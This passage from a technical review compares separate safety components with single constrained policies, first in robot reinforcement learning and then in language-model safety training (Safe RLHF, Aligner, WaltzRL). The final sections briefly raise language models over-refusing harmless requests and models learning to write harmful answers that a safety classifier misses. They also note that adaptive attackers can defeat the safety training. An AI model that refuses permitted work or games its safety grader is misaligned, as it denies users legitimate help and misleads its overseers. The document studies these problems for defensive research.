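The measurements also fit the proposed explanation. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task, and the policy's cost kept spiking until the end of training. FDPI stored about ten times as many violations on most tasks. The critic's errors were also smaller with FDPI on the four tasks where Yang and colleagues checked its predictions against actual outcomes.

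Too many deliberate violations can hurt, though. When the second policy started at 50% feasible states instead of 95%, the average cost over eight tasks was about seven times higher. Doubling the permitted difference between the two policies also raised the average cost twentyfold and almost eliminated the return on Car Push.

FDPI is intended for simulators, where a deliberate crash does no damage. On a physical robot, a designer would need another source of examples, such as the recorded violations that Recovery RL starts with.

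FDPI has two policies during training, but the finished robot runs only the main one, without a filter, so FDPI is a single-policy design. The version in which the paradox occurred is also a single-policy design. The problem affects any critic that learns from the current policy's data. It may be worse in a decomposed design if the filter learns during task training, because a good filter removes violations from the data even while the task policy still proposes unsafe actions.

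Rare violations also make testing difficult. Yu and colleagues note that checking a violation target takes much more testing as the target approaches zero. If violations are independent, a tester needs about 6,000 steps without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 2,000. For a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

### Overconfidence in unfamiliar states

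Even a critic trained on many violations can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. An ordinary critic outputs a single number for risk and doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. If the critic wrongly predicts low risk in an unfamiliar state, a recovery policy that depends on that prediction will not take over.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add a measure of uncertainty to the switching rule. Their critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. The first, m, gives the predicted risk after a conversion to the range from 0 to 1. The other three, ν, α and β, give the uncertainty about that prediction:

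uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

Here ν is the strength of the evidence for the critic's prediction. Training adds an extra penalty when the prediction is wrong and ν is high.

The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. In the researchers' test on a physical robot, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Suppose an action has a predicted risk of 0.2, with α = 3 and β = 1. If ν is 10, the uncertainty is 0.05 and the task policy keeps control. If ν is 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over, even though the predicted risk is still 0.2.

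The robot, a Franka arm, had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Before training, people recorded 200 demonstrations of guiding the arm away from near-failures, and the recovery policy learned from these. Each method then trained on the physical robot in three separate three-hour runs. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per run and the success rate of the finished policy over 50 attempts.

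| Method | Success | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety method | 71% | 56 |
| SAC, no safety method | 61% | 49 |
| SAC with a constraint penalty | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery policy with an ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, switching on risk alone | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, switching on risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

Most of the gain came from the uncertainty threshold. With risk alone, SEVI did about as well as the ordinary critic with the same recovery policy. Adding the uncertainty threshold cut unsafe events by 53%. In two simulated tasks, it cut them by 34% when the robot had to pull a block from a stack, but by only 14% when it had to carry a nut to a peg.

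The critic's uncertainty also fell when Shithil and Liu gave it more training data from the same region, as it should if the uncertainty reflects missing evidence. But the critic still missed many failures in unfamiliar conditions. When they added distracting objects and changed the cable layout in the USB task, it detected 57% of unsafe attempts, compared with 51% for the ordinary critic. It also raised fewer false alarms, correctly classifying 91% of safe attempts, compared with the ordinary critic's 65%.

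Another method trains several critics and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Under the same changes, it detected 43% of unsafe attempts and classified 85% of safe ones correctly. Shithil and Liu emphasise that SEVI is faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision compared with 8.2, but both methods were fast enough for this robot, which acted only ten times a second.

The uncertainty estimate also comes from a neural network, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar states too. Even when the estimate is right, the recovery policy may not be able to recover from such a state. It learned from a limited set of human recoveries, with the same critic's risk estimates as its reward, and a state that is new to the critic may well be new to the recovery policy. Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee safety, and they report that control can switch back and forth repeatedly near failures early in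 training.

Unfamiliar states are also a problem for a single policy. The one with a constraint penalty had 37 unsafe events, about as many as the recovery policy with an ordinary critic, though the methods with a recovery policy could also learn from the human recoveries. A single policy could use uncertainty too, for example by penalizing uncertain actions during training. But if it runs alone after training, nothing checks whether it is in an unfamiliar state. A separate component can check this at every step and hand over control if it has a better response available.

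A critic's mistakes also affect the two designs differently after training. A finished single policy no longer uses the critic, but it may have learned bad behavior from the critic's wrong estimates. In a decomposed design, the critic may still run on the finished robot, where each false alarm interrupts the task. This makes its mistakes easier to observe and sometimes easier to fix. An engineer can adjust a threshold without retraining the task policy, although the policy may then have to adapt to a different pattern of interventions.

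### Constraints that apply almost everywhere

Yu and colleagues claim that SEditor learns faster when the best action for the task is often already safe. This happens when the constraint is sparse, such as avoiding a few obstacles on an open floor. A speed limit is usually a dense constraint, because a robot rewarded for speed will tend to exceed it at almost every step.

In some of Ji and colleagues' velocity tasks, several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body. Without constraints, the ant and half-cheetah robots broke the speed limit on most steps, between 859 and 981 of the 1,000 in an episode. With a multiplier, they broke it less than once per episode. On one half-cheetah task, this reduced the return from 5,062 to 1,439. Much of that loss may be unavoidable, because the task rewards the speed that the constraint forbids.

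A dense constraint removes one of SEditor's advantages, because the editor can no longer output a correction near zero in most states. It has to learn how to walk or run at the permitted speed. Action aliasing may also become more common, because the editor may reduce every fast proposal to the same permitted speed.

But dense constraints can be easier to learn, since violations are frequent at first and the critic gets plenty of examples. Speed limits also need little foresight, because a change in force affects speed at once. A wall is harder because the robot may go hundreds of steps without any risk of hitting it, then have to start braking well before reaching it.

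Yang and colleagues' results for SAC with a multiplier fit this account. This is the kind of single policy that SEditor was compared with. On HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, which have speed limits, it got at least 96% of the best return in the table, with almost no violations. On Point Goal and Point Push, which have sparse obstacles, it got only 55% and 64% of the best return.

The evidence on decomposed designs is mixed. In the SafeRL-Kit comparison described earlier, Safety Layer and Recovery RL had far higher costs than single policies on a speed-limit task. This result partly reflects a poor test of the safety layer. Zhang and colleagues gave every method a cost of either 0 or 1, whereas Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for a quantity that changes smoothly. With a limit of 1.5 metres per second, speeds of 0.5 and 1.4 both have a cost of 0, so the cost doesn't indicate that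 the robot is approaching the limit. The layer might have done much better if it had been given the measured speed.

By contrast, the regulator that scales actions down did well on five velocity tasks, and SEditor was close behind it on several of them, so decomposed designs can handle speed limits. SEditor also had a large lead in the car race with obstacles, where many of its corrections were as large as possible, which suggests that it does not need its corrections to be sparse. But neither experiment compared SEditor with a single policy of the same total size on a dense speed limit, so it is unclear whether SEditor would still outperform one there.

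The robot's body can affect which method works better as much as the constraint does. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), single policies with a multiplier were the safest overall. Hierarchical methods, which correct a policy's actions, were less safe and did particularly badly on the Ant robot. On robot arms, however, the policies with a multiplier did poorly on reward, while the hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety.

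Energy limits raise a different problem, because they usually apply to a total. Suppose a robot has 100 units of energy for a delivery. A filter that cannot observe the remaining charge has to limit each action separately, which might block a steep but worthwhile climb. If the state includes the remaining charge, the filter can allow any action that leaves enough energy to stop safely. A task policy trained through this filter can learn where to use its energy, because wasting it early reduces later reward. This works for a hard limit on each trip, but a limit on average energy use over many trips is a budget, so the filter would again need information about which trips justify extra energy.

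## Separate safety components in language-model training

A language model that answers people's questions has to balance similar aims. It should be helpful, but fully answering some requests would help somebody do harm. Refusing is usually safe, just as a robot is usually safe if it stays still, but a model that refuses too often is not very useful. Researchers therefore count both unsafe answers and over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, such as a question about how to steal someone's heart.

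In the simplest version of the problem, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Two scores and one policy

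Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the constrained MDP to this problem. They separate the signals for helpfulness and harm but train a single policy:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 categories of harm. They then compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model C learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. C is trained to be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.
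3. PPO trains the language model to increase the average R while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average C within a limit.

The reward model estimates the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

1/(1 + e^−(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. From the second round, the researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to its training prompts, so the multiplier does not explain all of this improvement.

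Two comparisons support keeping the signals separate. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. A model trained on the overall preference became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two aims as well as the multiplier did. They did not test a separate safety component, and their main results don't include an over-refusal rate.

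Dai and colleagues first require C to be at most zero for every answer. They then limit only the average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe. This limit is more lenient than the limits on averages in robotics, because C can be negative. If C is −3 for two answers and 2 for two others, the average is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though half the answers are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and reports that about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. Its own method counts negative values of C as zero, so safe answers can't make up for unsafe ones, and only a few answers per batch remained unsafe.

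*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor, HC-RLHF, that replaces the average constraint with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates text.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that read both images and text, adds a second budget for over-refusal:

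average p_h on harmful prompts ≤ ε_h, and average p_r on harmless prompts ≤ ε_r

Here p_h is the probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, and p_r is the probability that an answer is a refusal. Each limit ε has its own multiplier. A model that refuses everything satisfies the first limit but breaks the second.

A single policy can also be trained without a multiplier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content according to its severity and gives credit for partial help, such as general information without dangerous instructions. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, this training improved both helpfulness and safety on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. The model comparison is weaker evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

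### How much do the aims conflict?

Dai and colleagues say that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that the two are positively correlated in language models, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robots. In its experiments, a model trained only to be helpful was judged more harmless than the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF did better on both aims, with win rates of 76.5% for harmlessness and 79.4% for helpfulness. The model trained only to be helpful had a win rate of 72.5% for helpfulness.

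The Safe RLHF model also had a higher average reward than the model trained only on reward, 4.05 compared with 2.78. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the reward-only model must have fallen well short of it.

Both claims can be true if the aims agree on most prompts and conflict on a few. Clearer answers to medical questions are often safer too, but a clearer answer about how to make a weapon is more dangerous. The more often the aims agree, the less often their gradients conflict, which weakens one argument for a separate safety component.

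### Correcting a finished answer

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to correct its answers. The arrangement resembles SEditor's. The second model reads the question and the complete answer, then produces the final version by copying the answer, changing part of it or rewriting it.

The training uses no reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues collected answers to about 27,000 questions and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revise them, leaving good answers as they were. The corrector learns to maximise

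log μ(y_c | y_o, x)

which is the log-probability it gives to the revised answer y_c after reading the question x and the original answer y_o. Before this, a warm-up stage trains it simply to copy answers, and this improved the final results. Copying has the same role as a correction of zero in SEditor. Unlike SEditor's task policy, however, the answering model never adapts to the corrections.

Ji and colleagues tested a corrector with 7 billion parameters on 11 answering models. On two sets of safety-related questions, it improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The abstract's figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, averages separate tests of empathy and reasoning about dialogue. Models that were already cautious gained less in safety. For Llama 2 70B, harmlessness rose by only 2.4% and 4.1% on the two sets, and helpfulness fell by 6.6% on one of them. The corrector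 improved both helpfulness and harmlessness for Beaver-7B, which was trained with Safe RLHF, so designers can combine the two methods.

Ji and colleagues compared the original Alpaca-7B plus a corrector with three fine-tuned versions of Alpaca-7B used without one. On harmlessness, the corrected answers were 22% better than those of the RLHF version, but less than 1% better than those of the versions trained by supervised learning and by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. On helpfulness, the corrected answers were between 23% and 49% better. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many answers were unsafe or how many harmless requests the models refused.

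The comparison did not match inference compute, the computation needed to produce each answer. The corrector adds a second model that must process every answer, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Their efficiency claim is about training. They estimate that RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 22.5 times the resources of training the 7-billion-parameter corrector.

They also compared the corrector with two ways of prompting a model to criticise and revise its own answers, which use extra inference compute but no second model. The corrector produced the largest harmlessness gain for three of the four models tested and the largest helpfulness gain for three. With GPT-4, self-critique improved helpfulness by 27%, compared with 17% for the corrector, but improved harmlessness by 15%, compared with 27% for the corrector. The models had not been specially trained to revise their own answers,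 so the result does not show that a model with that training would need a separate corrector.

Later correctors intervene at different points. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects each sentence in turn, and *RISA* (2026) inspects finished answers and corrects refusals. The corrector in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) returns an empty string when it finds no harm, so it doesn't have to copy safe answers.

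### An answering model and a feedback model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train two models together by reinforcement learning. In their system, WaltzRL, a conversation agent answers the user and a feedback agent comments on the answer:

1. The conversation agent writes a first answer.
2. The feedback agent labels the answer for safety and over-refusal, and writes a suggestion.
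3. If it labels the answer unsafe or over-refusing, the conversation agent reads the suggestion and writes a new answer. Otherwise the user gets the first answer.

The conversation agent writes the final answer in either case, so the feedback agent can advise but not overrule it. WaltzRL also separates the aims less than SEditor does, because its conversation agent earns a reward of 1 for an answer that is safe and does not over-refuse, and 0 otherwise.

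The feedback agent's reward is

0.65·D·L + 0.25·L + 0.1·F

where D is the change in the conversation agent's reward after the feedback, L is 1 if both labels are correct, and F is 1 if the output has the right format. If the agent correctly labels an answer unsafe and its suggestion leads to a good answer, it earns 1. If the suggestion doesn't help, it earns 0.35.

In the first stage of training, only the feedback agent learns. In the second, both agents learn and the reward no longer includes the middle term, because most first answers are now good and the feedback agent might otherwise overfit to that label. As a result, the second-stage reward does not discourage false alarms on good answers. If the feedback agent wrongly flags a good answer, L is 0, so it receives 0.1 whether or not the revision is worse, the same reward it would receive for leaving the answer alone.

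Zhang and colleagues used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The single-model baseline was another copy, trained with the conversation agent's reward. They also tested Llama Guard 4, a safeguard that substitutes a refusal for any answer it classifies as unsafe. The table gives averages over three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| Arrangement | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals |
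|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with safeguard | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Single model trained on both aims | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Single trained model with safeguard | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Original model in both roles, no further training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

WaltzRL produced 70% fewer unsafe answers than the single trained model and slightly fewer over-refusals. The safeguard also reduced unsafe answers, but it increased over-refusals because it blocks a whole answer even if only a small part seems risky. Training the conversation agent together with the feedback agent nearly halved over-refusals compared with training the feedback agent alone. This fits the robotics evidence for training a task policy with its safety component in place.

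A model trained with feedback may come to depend on that feedback, just as a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on the filter. *SafeBranch* (2026) found this in agents that carry out physical tasks. When tested without a safety critic's guidance, agents that had the guidance in their training prompts acted less safely than agents trained on the same data with the guidance removed. WaltzRL trains the conversation agent on both first answers and revisions, and the agent's first answers improved during training. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the conversation agent's rates of unsafe answers and over-refusals without the feedback agent.

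### Model size and inference compute

WaltzRL was larger than the single model it was compared with and used more inference compute. It has two models with 8 billion parameters each, while the baseline has one. The feedback agent also has to assess every answer, and the conversation agent sometimes has to write a second one. Revisions were rare on ordinary requests, at 6.7%, but the feedback agent requested them for 43.1% of the harmless prompts in one over-refusal test.

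The extra compute probably accounts for part of the gain. When one model took both roles without further training, unsafe answers and over-refusals each fell by about half. The next step would be to train one model by reinforcement learning to answer, criticise its answer and revise it. If it matched WaltzRL, the benefit would come from the extra pass rather than from separate parameters.

Model size can also affect safety results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes enlarging the teacher model used in safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method. Over-refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but performance on harmful requests got slightly worse. WaltzRL therefore also needs to be compared with a single 16-billion-parameter model.

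### No known safe set and no objective cost

The separation theorem assumes a filter that correctly identifies safe actions. An engineer can calculate which actions are safe for a robot braking before a wall, but nobody has a comparable formula for a language model's answers. However, if a refusal counts as harmless, every prompt has a safe response, so there are no infeasible states. A perfect classifier could let every safe answer through and replace the rest with refusals, and a model trained with this filter could in theory match the best safe model.

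Llama Guard makes classification errors, and Zhang and colleagues added it to the single model only after training, so the model could not learn which answers the filter would block. The rise in over-refusals from 8.6% to 14.9% therefore shows the effect of adding an imperfect filter to a finished model and does not contradict the theorem.

The cost is also harder to measure. A simulator can record exactly when a robot enters a hazard, but whether an answer is harmful depends on human judgement, and the crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study often disagreed. The study's cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety labels on 95.62% of test answers in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. A policy that satisfies its cost limit may therefore still write answers that people consider harmful.

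WaltzRL uses a classifier called WildGuard both to reward answers during training and to score the final tests. If the models learned to write harmful answers that WildGuard misses, the reported rates of harmful answers would be too low. The single model was also trained on WildGuard's judgements, so this problem affects the absolute rates more clearly than the comparison between it and WaltzRL. Zhang and colleagues also knew from the source of each training prompt whether it was harmful, but real users' questions come without that label.

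Some of the arguments for separation in robotics don't carry over either. When the whole answer is one action, neither aim requires planning ahead, so Yu and colleagues' argument that safety needs less foresight than task performance doesn't apply. Their point that most proposals need no correction does apply to ordinary questions, where WaltzRL rarely called for a revision.

Users can also search for prompts that defeat the safety training, whereas a pillar in a simulator doesn't respond to the robot's policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to fool both agents in WaltzRL, but they tested only fixed sets of attack prompts. They acknowledge that attacks that adapt to the system are stronger, so the 3.7% rate may not hold against a persistent attacker.
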